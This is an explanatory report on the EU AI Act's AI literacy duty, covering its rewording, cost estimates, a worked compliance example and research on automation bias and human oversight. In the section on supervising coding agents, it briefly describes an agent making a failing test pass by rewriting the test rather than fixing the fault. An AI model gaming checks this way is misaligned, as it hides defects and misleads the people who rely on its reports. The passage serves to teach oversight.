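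However, the estimate gives no value to the training itself. A firm that spends its extra €1,000 on legal advice and paperwork would lose little if the duty ended. A firm that spends it on teaching 20 people to check a chatbot's answers, at €50 each, would save the money only by ending the teaching, and would be no better off if the teaching prevented even one €1,000 mistake a year. The survey suggests that at least some of the money went on dealing with uncertainty, but it does not show how much. The estimate therefore does not show whether ending the duty would have left the economy better off.

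The Commission estimated that all its changes to the AI Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. The change to the literacy duty made up about 52% of this, a share that depended on a guess about one cost. The next-largest item, the delay to the high-risk requirements, was expected to save €68 million to €204 million. If the delay saved only the lower amount, literacy would account for about three quarters of the total.

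The estimate also does not apply to the law that Parliament and the Council adopted, because organisations still have a duty. They may spend less on working out what "sufficient" means, but they still have to organise and pay for training.

### No separate impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment for major proposals, comparing the costs and benefits of different options, but it did not publish one for the Digital Omnibus on AI. It told the European Parliament and the Council of the EU that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare.

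This is hard to accept for Article 4. The Commission could have kept the duty and published guidance, exempted the smallest firms, lowered the required level or ended the duty. Parliament and the Council later chose a combination of these. According to Parliament's research briefing, the Commission's own guidelines call for an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between options, and Parliament had asked in September 2025 for one with every legislative proposal. Removing a duty from hundreds of thousands of firms is also more than a technical change.

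The Commission had also not assessed the duty when lawmakers introduced it. Its 2021 impact assessment covered its own proposal for the AI Act, which contained no literacy article. The EU has therefore adopted the duty and then weakened it without officially comparing its costs and benefits. Parliament and the Council are partly to blame, because they added the duty.

### The case for keeping the duty

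The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but opposed the change to AI literacy. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, also opposed the change and thought the whole package went far beyond the "targeted" changes the Commission had described. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted organisations to keep their duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who work with AI. The research briefing reports all three positions.

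An example illustrates the doctors' position. Suppose a clinic lets its doctors use a general chatbot to summarise letters from other hospitals, and the chatbot sometimes leaves out a drug allergy. A doctor who knows this will check the original letter. Under the Commission's proposal, the AI Act would not have required the clinic to tell her this, even if the government encouraged it to. Medical law might still hold the clinic responsible, but only after a patient had been harmed.

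The Commission replied to such worries that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to trained and competent people. That duty would not help the doctor if the chatbot was not a high-risk system. It also would not have helped anyone before the high-risk requirements started to apply, a start that the same proposal postponed.

The Commission argued that companies train their staff without a legal duty, and used this to lower its estimate of the cost. This is in tension with its case for ending the duty. If nearly all companies train staff anyway, the duty costs little and there is little to gain by ending it, but if many do not, encouragement may not be enough for them. The Commission's best answer is that the duty mostly made companies pay for legal advice and records. The survey partly supports this, but it covered companies that had volunteered to comply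 early. They were probably among the least likely to need a legal duty, so the survey is weak evidence about companies that had never considered training anyone.

The critics kept a duty on organisations, but the doctors did not get the level of AI literacy they had asked for. Under the 2024 text, a doctor whose colleagues trusted the chatbot's summaries could have asked whether the clinic had done its best to bring them to a sufficient level. Now she can ask only whether it has taken suitable measures to help them learn.

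## What an organisation does to comply

Neither version of Article 4 lists suitable measures, so each employer has to choose its own. In practice, an employer can list its AI systems, identify the people who operate them, note what those people know and whom the systems affect, choose measures, record them, and revise them when the tools change. The article expressly requires only that the employer take measures and consider people's knowledge, the context of use and those affected.

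Much of the published advice predates the rewording of July 2026. The German guidance paper *KI-Kompetenzen nach Artikel 4 KI-Verordnung* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify how organisations should build competence, which is still true. The Bundesnetzagentur has since published guidance on the new text. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote its guide *Building AI literacy* (2025) for the old duty to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, and does not seem to have revised it. The European Commission updated its questions and answers on 27 July 2026, the day the new wording took effect.

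### Finding out that the duty exists

A small firm that wants to know what the AI Act requires may start with a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Ten covered the prohibited practices and ten covered the classification of high-risk systems, but only six covered Article 4, on AI literacy. The researchers also entered six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, into the eight tools that use a questionnaire. Only three mentioned AI literacy obligations in their reports.

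Tao and colleagues suggest that checkers omit AI literacy because most of them ask about one AI system at a time, whereas literacy concerns the whole organisation. The omission is worst for firms that use only harmless systems, since they have few other duties under the Act. The owner of such a firm could describe its spam filter, read that the risk is minimal and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to do.

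Some checkers leave out Article 4, the AI literacy duty, but they may not be the ones most people use. The Commission's own checker covers it, as does one that had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Even a checker that mentions the duty may not help an organisation much in deciding what to do next. On average, 65% of the sentences in a checker's report contained a hedging expression such as "may", and most sentences with words like "must" or "should" did not give practical instructions.

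### Listing the systems and the people

Suppose a furniture wholesaler employs 200 people. Its IT manager knows of two AI systems, a general chatbot for office staff and a coding agent, which is a program that writes and changes software with little supervision. When he asks each department, he finds a third. A software update added a feature that ranks CVs to the recruiters' applicant database, and they have been using it since. He would have missed it if he had looked only at contracts, because the firm bought the database before it had any AI.

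An employer can hardly consider the context of use without knowing which AI systems its staff use, though Article 4 does not require a list. In the 2025 version of the Commission's questions and answers, the minimum includes asking which AI the organisation uses, what opportunities and dangers that AI brings, and whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects a full inventory that also records each system's purpose, whether that purpose is desirable and how autonomously the system works. The wholesaler can keep this inventory in a spreadsheet with three rows.

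It then identifies the users. The chatbot has 150, the CV-ranking tool has 8 and the coding agent has 12, two of whom are freelancers. The other 30 people work in the warehouse and use no AI. The law covers the freelancers because they use the agent on the wholesaler's behalf. According to the Commission's 2025 answers, contractors need the appropriate skills for their task, as employees do, but whether a contract should require proof depends on the system and its risk. The wholesaler could therefore accept the freelancers' evidence of earlier training and teach them only what is specific to its systems.

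Clemens (2026), who runs a platform for freelancers, advises them in *EU AI Act Article 4* to have such evidence ready. He recommends a one-page note on which AI tools they use, their role under the Act, the risks and their precautions, plus a dated list of what they have read, watched or tried out. His claim that the duty also applies to freelancers without staff is doubtful, because a deployer must support the AI literacy of its staff and of others who use AI on its behalf, and someone who works alone has neither. The note would still be useful to a client who owes the duty.

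Article 4 requires nothing for the 30 warehouse workers. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief written for the new wording, goes further than the law and recommends that all staff have a general awareness of which AI systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. This is sensible if, for example, office staff use the chatbot to write safety instructions for the warehouse.

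### Noting what people know and whom they affect

The employer must take account of what people know, but does not have to test them. The Commission said so in 2025, when the duty still referred to a sufficient level of literacy. The case for a compulsory test is weaker now that the text expressly says employers need not guarantee anyone's level of literacy. A manager can ask the eight recruiters what they already know, or watch two of them work through a batch of applications.

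The wholesaler's recruiters know a lot about hiring but have never been told how the tool calculates its ranking. The people affected are applicants, who could miss out on a job because of an error they never hear about. The tool may also be ranking texts that other AI systems wrote. The Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that the use of AI in recruitment is rising sharply among applicants as well as employers.

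The developers know the most about software, but they may still need training. According to the Commission's 2025 answers, an employer can normally treat people with a degree or experience in AI development as literate without further action, depending on the tool and their qualifications. But the employer should check that they know the risks of the organisation's own systems and consider whether they need to learn about law and ethics. The wholesaler's developers can easily read the agent's code, but several don't know that the agent can access a database of customers' addresses.

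### Choosing the measures

The Commission does not prescribe a format, so employers can choose courses, written guidance, demonstrations or anything else that supports literacy. In its updated answers, as Clemens quotes them, the Commission still rejects "strict requirements or mandatory trainings" and says that "there is no need for a certificate". In the 2025 version, it also said that organisations need no AI officer or governance board to comply with Article 4.

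Certificates, annual courses and end-of-course quizzes are therefore customs, not legal requirements. Some may be good, but companies that sell training have an interest in making them look compulsory. *Formations IA* (2026), a column in the French business publication Journal du Net, argues that many sellers use fear of AI Act fines to create urgency, and that this harms the learning they claim to support. Interface recommends against a certificate for now, because nobody has validated a way to measure AI literacy at work. It warns that a certificate could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses.

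An employer can consult the Commission's online repository of AI literacy practices. It holds more than 40, which the Commission collected through two surveys, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. They include programmes for developers, administrators, legal staff, vendors and clients. The Commission checks contributions for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate or endorse them, so a practice's inclusion does not show that it works. An organisation that copies one gets no presumption of compliance.

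The Commission says it offers its own staff separate learning packages for generalists, managers and developers, and labels the courses in them essential, highly recommended or recommended. Staff can also find training materials for each AI tool on an internal website, attend regular question sessions and ask AI experts questions in a community of practice. A firm of 200 people could not build all of this, but it could offer separate packages for different roles and name one person to answer questions.

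The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) takes a similar approach in its *AI Verordening Blauwdruk Geletterdheidsprogramma*, a blueprint for a continuous programme with different modules for each audience and level of risk. Smaller employers can use free courses for the general part. Interface points to Elements of AI, a Finnish course with more than two million enrolments. AI Campus, a German learning platform, offers an introduction to AI and a course on the Act (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026). These courses can explain why a chatbot invents sources, but not how the wholesaler's recruiters can correct a wrong score.

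The wholesaler settles on three courses. The table counts only the time of the people who attend, at €40 an hour.

| Group | People | Hours each | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 150 | 1 | 150 | €6,000 |
| Recruiters | 8 | 6 | 48 | €1,920 |
| Developers | 12 | 4 | 48 | €1,920 |
| Total | 170 | | 246 | €9,840 |

The total is almost ten times the €1,000 a year that the Commission assumed Article 4 costs a firm beyond the training it would provide anyway. The figures are not directly comparable, because the wholesaler might have trained its developers even without the law. But the example shows that staff time adds up quickly, even when most people attend for only an hour.

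The chatbot users spend their hour on mistakes they are likely to encounter. They get three answers to customers' questions and check them against the order system to find the one with a delivery time the chatbot made up. They also learn which customer data they must not enter and whom to ask when unsure. Interface would consider this enough for occasional users, but would teach more to people whose jobs depend on the chatbot. If 20 of the 150 use it to answer customers all day, they probably need a second session on checking its answers and on copyright and disclosure.

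The recruiters first read the provider's instructions, which list the tool's known weaknesses. They then read 40 old applications without the ranking, choose ten people to interview and compare their choices with the tool's top ten. They have to explain each disagreement, and they see good candidates they would have missed if they had read only the top of the list. They also practise overriding a score and learn to spot patterns such as low scores for people who have taken parental leave. Because a CV-ranking tool is a high-risk system, the same training will help the firm prepare for Article 26(2).

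The developers need different skills, because their tool does not wait for someone to use its answer before it acts.

### Supervising agents

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, so the user can check it first. A coding agent opens and changes files, runs commands and installs software before its user sees a result, and one request can lead to dozens of such steps.

Suppose an agent does a task in 60 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the agent does not correct. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of such tasks contain a mistake. A developer could spend a minute checking each step, but that would take an hour per task and might use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

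Checking only the final result is quicker but can miss problems. If a developer asks an AI agent to make a failing software test pass, the agent may repair the fault or rewrite the test so that the fault no longer shows. Either way, the developer sees a message that all tests have passed.

The four-hour course therefore spends less time on judging finished code and more on delegating. The developers practise stating what the agent may not touch, and give it a copy of the code without access to the customer database. They learn to check its log for signs that it has strayed from the task, and to stop it and undo its changes. They also decide which actions need their approval. If the agent requested approval 80 times a day, most people would soon click "yes" without reading, so it is better to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or releasing software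 to customers.

The available guidance offers little help with this. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advises organisations to consider how autonomous each system is, and to give literacy more attention the more autonomous it is. Interface sorts people mainly by whether their job requires AI and whether the system is legally high-risk. Under its framework, a developer with an ordinary coding agent would learn mostly to write good instructions and verify outputs. Training in monitoring and intervention is for people who work with high-risk systems. The wholesaler's developers need that training too, although their agent is not on the Act's high-risk list. An employer that uses Interface's framework would do well to consider each system's autonomy too, as the Dutch authority advises.

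### The slide deck and the records

The wholesaler could instead have emailed the same 20 slides on "responsible AI" to all 200 people. If each person spent 15 minutes on them, this would take 50 hours and cost €2,000, which is €7,840 less than the three courses.

On a lenient reading, the slides might satisfy Article 4. They are a measure, they support literacy at least a little, and the employer does not have to guarantee that anyone learns from them. For people who use the chatbot once a week, a good set of slides may be a reasonable choice. The argument is much weaker for the recruiters. They received the same slides as the accounts department, so the wholesaler would have to explain how it had considered the recruiters' knowledge, the use of the tool in hiring and the effect on applicants.

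The difference would probably show in an employer's records. Article 4 does not mention records, but an employer without any would find it hard to show what it had done. In its updated answers, again as quoted by Clemens, the Commission says that organisations can keep an internal record of training and other guidance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends documenting the approach and the progress made. For people whose job requires AI, Interface recommends training records for each system and a written explanation of how the training fits their roles and risks. For those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, it also recommends a documented assessment of their competence and a record of who is responsible for oversight, with both reviewed at least once a year.

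The wholesaler's record of the slides might be a single line: "AI literacy, March 2026, sent to 198, opened by 169". The line does not name an AI system or explain why the content was chosen. It also does not show whether the recruiters are among the 29 people who never opened the email. The two freelancers are not among the 198 because they have no company email address. If the CV-ranking feature was added in June, the recruiters' only training also predates it.

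A useful record for the recruiters could fit on half a page. It could name the tool and its version, the eight people and the date, and explain that the course concentrates on wrongly rejected applicants because an error would hurt them most. It could add that the recruiters found four of the six ranking errors the trainer had planted, and that the firm arranged another session on the two they missed. The law does not require such a test, and the result would be slightly embarrassing to show an inspector, but the firm learns something from it about what its staff can do that it could not learn from an attendance list.

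Good paperwork doesn't guarantee good training either. A consultant could sell the wholesaler a well-written explanation for each group, and the firm could then show everyone the same video. An inspector who read only the documents might prefer this firm to one with an excellent trainer and untidy notes.

### When the tools change

Article 4 sets no date for repeating or revising the measures. Many employers are used to annual refresher courses in subjects such as fire safety, and Clemens suggests a yearly review even for freelancers. A fixed date makes the review harder to forget, but AI products can change several times a year. Because the employer has to consider the context in which people use a system, training that suited the old version may be inadequate after an update.

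Suppose the wholesaler holds its courses in September, and in January the chatbot's supplier adds a function that sends emails and changes orders. The 150 office workers have learned to check an answer before they use it, but the chatbot can now promise a customer a refund before anyone has read the message. If the firm waits for its next annual review, the workers will spend eight months using an AI agent when they have only been trained to use a chatbot.

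The firm could give all 150 another hour of training, on limits, approvals and how to undo an action, for a further €6,000. But if only 20 of them need the new function, the firm could switch it off for the other 130 and train the 20 for two hours each, which would cost €1,600.

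## Whether training changes how people use AI

Whether the furniture wholesaler's three courses are worth the time depends on what the staff do differently afterwards, which a quiz about how chatbots work cannot show. Some researchers test this by teaching people about AI, letting them work with an AI system that makes mistakes, and recording what they do. Some lessons change behaviour within days. Others mainly make people suspicious of good advice. Doctors with 20 hours of training still do worse when the AI's advice contains errors.

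### Why less reliance is the wrong measure

A course can reduce overreliance by making people distrust everything an AI system produces, but they will then accept less of its correct output too. Reduced overreliance is therefore not enough to show that a course worked.

Suppose an insurer's claims handlers use a tool that gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases. When they reject its advice, their own decisions are right half the time. Before training, they follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. After a course full of alarming AI mistakes, they follow 75% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

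| Out of 100 cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice | 72 | 60 |
| Reject right advice but still decide correctly | 4 | 10 |
| Reject wrong advice and decide correctly | 4 | 6 |
| Total decided correctly | 80 | 76 |

Overreliance has fallen from 12 cases to 8, yet the handlers now make 4 more mistakes. They reject 4 more wrong recommendations, which prevents 2 mistakes, but they also reject 12 more correct ones, which causes 6.

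The result depends on how accurate the handlers are without the tool. If they were right 80% of the time when they rejected its advice, the same course would raise their total from 84.8 cases to 85.6. The result also depends on what each mistake costs. An insurer might accept four more small errors if the course prevented one very expensive one.

A useful experiment therefore has to record how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reports three studies of AI support, recommends evaluating the two separately.

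### Short lessons

Puppart and Aru did record both in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They gave 36 final-year school students in Estonia eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong. Nineteen students, chosen at random, first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

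The students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance. The students who had read the full text also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but went on to find the right one only 22 times.

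The students who read the full text also said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so an employer who relied only on a feedback form would have judged the lesson a success.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI system does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and the rejection of correct advice. Those studies used simulated AI systems, and people may trust ChatGPT differently. The newer study's sample of 36 is too small to overturn the older results, but its findings are a good reason not to assume that a page of warnings will work.

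A longer and more practical lesson did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

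The pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the control group. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They accepted good prompts about as often as the control group did, so they had not simply become suspicious of all prompts. Their answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

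However, the school chose which classes attended the workshop based on its timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The researchers had to leave out another 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If the absentees were weaker pupils, the results overstate the workshop's benefit.

Training can also make people harder to manipulate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or completed an interactive tutorial in which they acted as a language model in training, choosing the next word, imitating model answers and picking the reply that would earn a higher reward. Immediately afterwards, a chatbot tried to get them to donate to charity, give it money for no stated reason or book a hotel it was promoting.

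The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. If it had persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would have persuaded about 37% of those who did the tutorial. The estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. It also counts a refusal to donate to Save the Children as a success for the training, which is debatable. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a survey about trust would have missed the difference in behaviour.

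Other training aims to get people to use AI more. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly assigned 164 law students to sit an exam without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access and about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Access without training did not improve scores, but the trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained ones with access, roughly a third of a letter grade.

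The law students had apparently been using AI too little, at least for this exam, so a literacy course whose success was measured by a fall in AI use would have left them worse off.

### Training professionals

Professionals' knowledge of their subject helps them catch an AI system's mistakes, but less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

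*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who, unlike Dratsch's radiologists, had special training on AI. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, they diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

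The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

All the doctors in the trial were trained, so it cannot show that the course failed. Without the course, the gap might have been 25 points. The trial does show that 20 hours of training, far more than the wholesaler's recruiters would get, does not guarantee protection against wrong advice.

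A companion experiment shows why these doctors were right to consult the AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* gave some doctors with similar training access to GPT-4o, the same model as in the other trial, and others only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4o scored 71% and those without it 43%, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers led the study. Doctors who had learned to avoid AI would have escaped the planted errors but lost a much larger benefit.

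Office training is harder to evaluate. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested it on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant the employees used. One group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" through repeated exchanges, while the other had standard training on its features. Everyone then wrote a response to staff and public concerns about AI.

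The documents from the "thought partner" group scored 18.1 out of 20 on average and those from the other group 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. More than two thirds of all the documents got full marks, which left little room for improvement. A larger share of the "thought partner" documents got full marks (77% compared with 62%), but the researchers chose this comparison after they had seen the scores. Also, 55% of the "thought partner" group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the other group, and the two groups worked at different times of day. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the "thought partner" course was better, and it did not test whether anyone caught an AI error.

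The evidence on officials is even weaker. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports productivity gains in two Brazilian government cases after a course that covered AI's limits and how to review its output. But staff in a health department's control office also received a custom AI system, and the head of the unit had to approve every document the system helped to write. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the course contributed.

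Even comparing the ordinary work of trained and untrained recruiters can mislead about the effect of training. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studies recruiters at the job site Jobindex, who decide for each vacancy whether to look at an AI system's recommended candidates. They often base this decision on how difficult the vacancy seems and which industry it is in. If recruiters who had taken a course used the recommendations more and filled their posts faster, the course might have taught them something, or they might have had easier vacancies.

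### Practice with feedback

People can learn how far to trust an AI system by finding out when it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from a language model over several rounds and saw the correct answer each time. Within a few rounds, they adjusted how much they relied on the model based on its accuracy.

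*Learning to Trust* (2026) explains what such learning involves. A system may report 90% confidence when it is right only 70% of the time. To use its advice well, people have to remember how often it was right at each level of confidence, estimate what "90%" means, and adjust what they accept. This is hard to learn from a lecture because the correction differs between systems.

Most workplaces do not provide this feedback. A recruiter rarely learns that an applicant she rejected did well elsewhere. A person who asks for financial advice may wait years to find out whether it was good. The people who most need a chatbot's help are often the least able to see its mistakes, because they ask about things they do not know.

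An employer can create the feedback artificially, as the wholesaler's trainer did by planting ranking errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends that overseers train on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. The exercise should also include plenty of correct rankings, because if every example contains a mistake, the recruiters will learn to always expect one.

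It is less certain that the habit lasts once the feedback stops. A recruiter who knows that six errors are hidden in a pile of applications will look for them, but in her normal work nobody tells her how many there are, so she may check less carefully.

### What correlations cannot show

Many surveys link AI literacy to confidence or to heavier use of AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) surveyed about 380 students at an American university. Students who relied on AI more tended to think that it made their writing more original, and this link was a little stronger among those with higher AI literacy. Students who depended on AI also tended to feel more capable, but this link was a little weaker among those with higher literacy. Literacy's influence on each link accounted for less than 1% of the differences between students.

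These are the students' own ratings, so they do not show whether anyone's writing was more original. The survey also does not show what caused what. AI literacy may help students get more out of AI, but students who enjoy using AI may also learn more about it, and good writers may do well on all the questions for reasons unrelated to AI.

The same problem affects *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which attributes differences in how much workers gain from AI to practical skills, such as writing clear prompts and checking the output. That is plausible, but even if people with these skills gain more, a course in them might not give everyone else the same gain, because the skilled may also be quicker or more conscientious.

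A military comparison has the same weakness as evidence for training. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce automation bias. But the academy selects its cadets carefully, and they may have taken a military task more seriously than the public did. Overreliance was also not the main problem in either group, since both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

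The timing of a measurement can also make a correlation misleading. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), no measure taken before the task predicted which students would overrely on a chatbot, but the trust they reported afterwards correlated with overreliance (r = 0.44). Overreliance may have caused the trust rather than the reverse, because a student who has just accepted several wrong answers without noticing has every reason to report that the chatbot was trustworthy.

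In the French school, Clerc and colleagues also found practically no correlation (0.01) between pupils' scores on the science problems and their self-reported familiarity with AI, trust in it and views of its usefulness. An employer who asks staff to rate their own AI literacy from one to five will mostly learn how confident they are.

### Changing the system instead of the person

An employer can also try to reduce errors by changing the software or the job. A simple change is to hide the AI's answer until people have formed their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that laypeople and doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. The wholesaler's supplier could hide the ranking until a recruiter had picked her own ten applicants. She already has to do this once in her course,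 but the software could require it every time.

Other changes to the screen, such as adding explanations so that people can check the AI's advice, have mixed effects. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, showing the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while highlighting the relevant passages made no clear difference. On questions from the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* found that written explanations led people to accept correct advice most often and also to correct the most errors. On visual puzzles, an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. An employer would have to test explanations on its own task before relying on them.

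People are also less likely to correct an AI system when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If the wholesaler's recruiters can accept a score with one click but have to write a paragraph to change it, many wrong scores will go uncorrected, whatever they learned on the course.

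Time pressure may have a similar effect, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict and that the effect may depend on the task. Giving people more time therefore may not help.

Employers could also reward accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could either answer a question or say that they did not know. When they had access to AI advice that was usually wrong, they almost stopped saying "I don't know". Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions but were correct only about a third as often as people without AI, and they felt more confident. When paid for correct answers, they sought less advice and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

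People with formal authority to overrule a system may still not do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overseers must know they may override the system. It also argues that doing so must not harm their careers when their employer measures how much work they get through. Suppose a recruiter has to process 40 applications an hour and each override takes five minutes to justify. Four overrides use up a third of her hour, so she may let most wrong scores pass even if she recognises all of them.

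But a redesign can also fail. In an earlier part of the Gap experiment, Farach and colleagues told some pairs of employees to hold a video meeting, discuss a plan aloud and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Other pairs could work as they liked. The structured pairs' plans scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the other pairs, and 27% of the structured pairs produced no plan, compared with 4% of the others. Many pairs could not connect to meet. The AI grader tended to give longer documents higher scores, and the structured pairs worked in the afternoon, but neither seems likely to explain the whole difference.

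None of these experiments compared a course with a redesign in the same workplace, so they do not show which works better. A redesign has the advantage of also affecting people who skipped or forgot the course. But a bakery that subscribes to a general chatbot cannot redesign it, and can only teach its staff to use it well.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence shows people are generally unable to do what these policies ask. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and often cannot judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own.

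His second argument is that such policies can do harm. A government may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check each decision, even though that person cannot catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the caseworker who approved the decision rather than on the agency that bought the system or the company that built it. Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. An agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review this before the system goes into use.

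Much of the newer evidence, including the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan, supports his first argument. AHRQ, a US government health research agency, similarly warns that human review of medical AI relies on reviewers being effective and consistent, and that they aren't always.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee AI depends on conditions that designers and employers can change. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a detection task, like screening luggage. A screener's ability to tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one is separate from how readily she opens bags. By this account, Puppart and Aru's text made students question the AI's answers more often without making them noticeably better at choosing which ones to question. That failure is a reason to look for better training or tools, and does not prove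 that people cannot oversee AI.

In another reply, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes principles for organising oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Like Green, he wants organisations to check whether oversight works instead of trusting individual overseers.

A third reply is that imperfect oversight may still be better than none. Suppose an algorithm gets 20 of 100 benefit claims wrong. A caseworker corrects only 6 of the errors and spoils 2 correct decisions, but that still leaves 16 errors instead of 20. Green could answer that the agency might never have been allowed to use the algorithm if everyone had known to expect 16 errors, especially if caseworkers on their own made only 12. So the value of oversight depends partly on what the agency would have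 done without it.

Green's critique applies most directly to laws that allow a risky system on the condition that someone oversees it, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. Article 4 does not make the use of AI conditional on a successful check, so it is less likely to give a bad system false legitimacy. But an employer could still misuse training records in the way Green fears. If the wholesaler wrongly rejected an applicant, it could point to its six-hour course and blame the recruiter, even though she had only 90 seconds to read each application.

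### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments gave people a few tasks that mattered little to them, which may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Most of the studies that found bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their usual job. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. A loan officer may therefore be more careful with a real applicant than an online participant is with an invented one. But she may also be on her fiftieth application of the day, and few experiments reproduce that workload.

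The share of wrong advice matters even more. Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong in the Estonian experiment, as were half of the recommendations shown to the doctors in Pakistan who were given flawed advice. Researchers need errors to study how people respond to them, but such a high rate can make a course that makes people more suspicious look better than it is. If the insurer's tool were right in only 50 of 100 cases, such a course would raise the claims handlers' total of correct decisions from 57.5 to 58.75. If the tool were right in 80 cases, they would make 4 fewer correct decisions after the course, and at 95 they would make more than 6 fewer. With these figures, the course helps only if the tool is right less than about 57% of the time, and few firms would keep using such an inaccurate tool.

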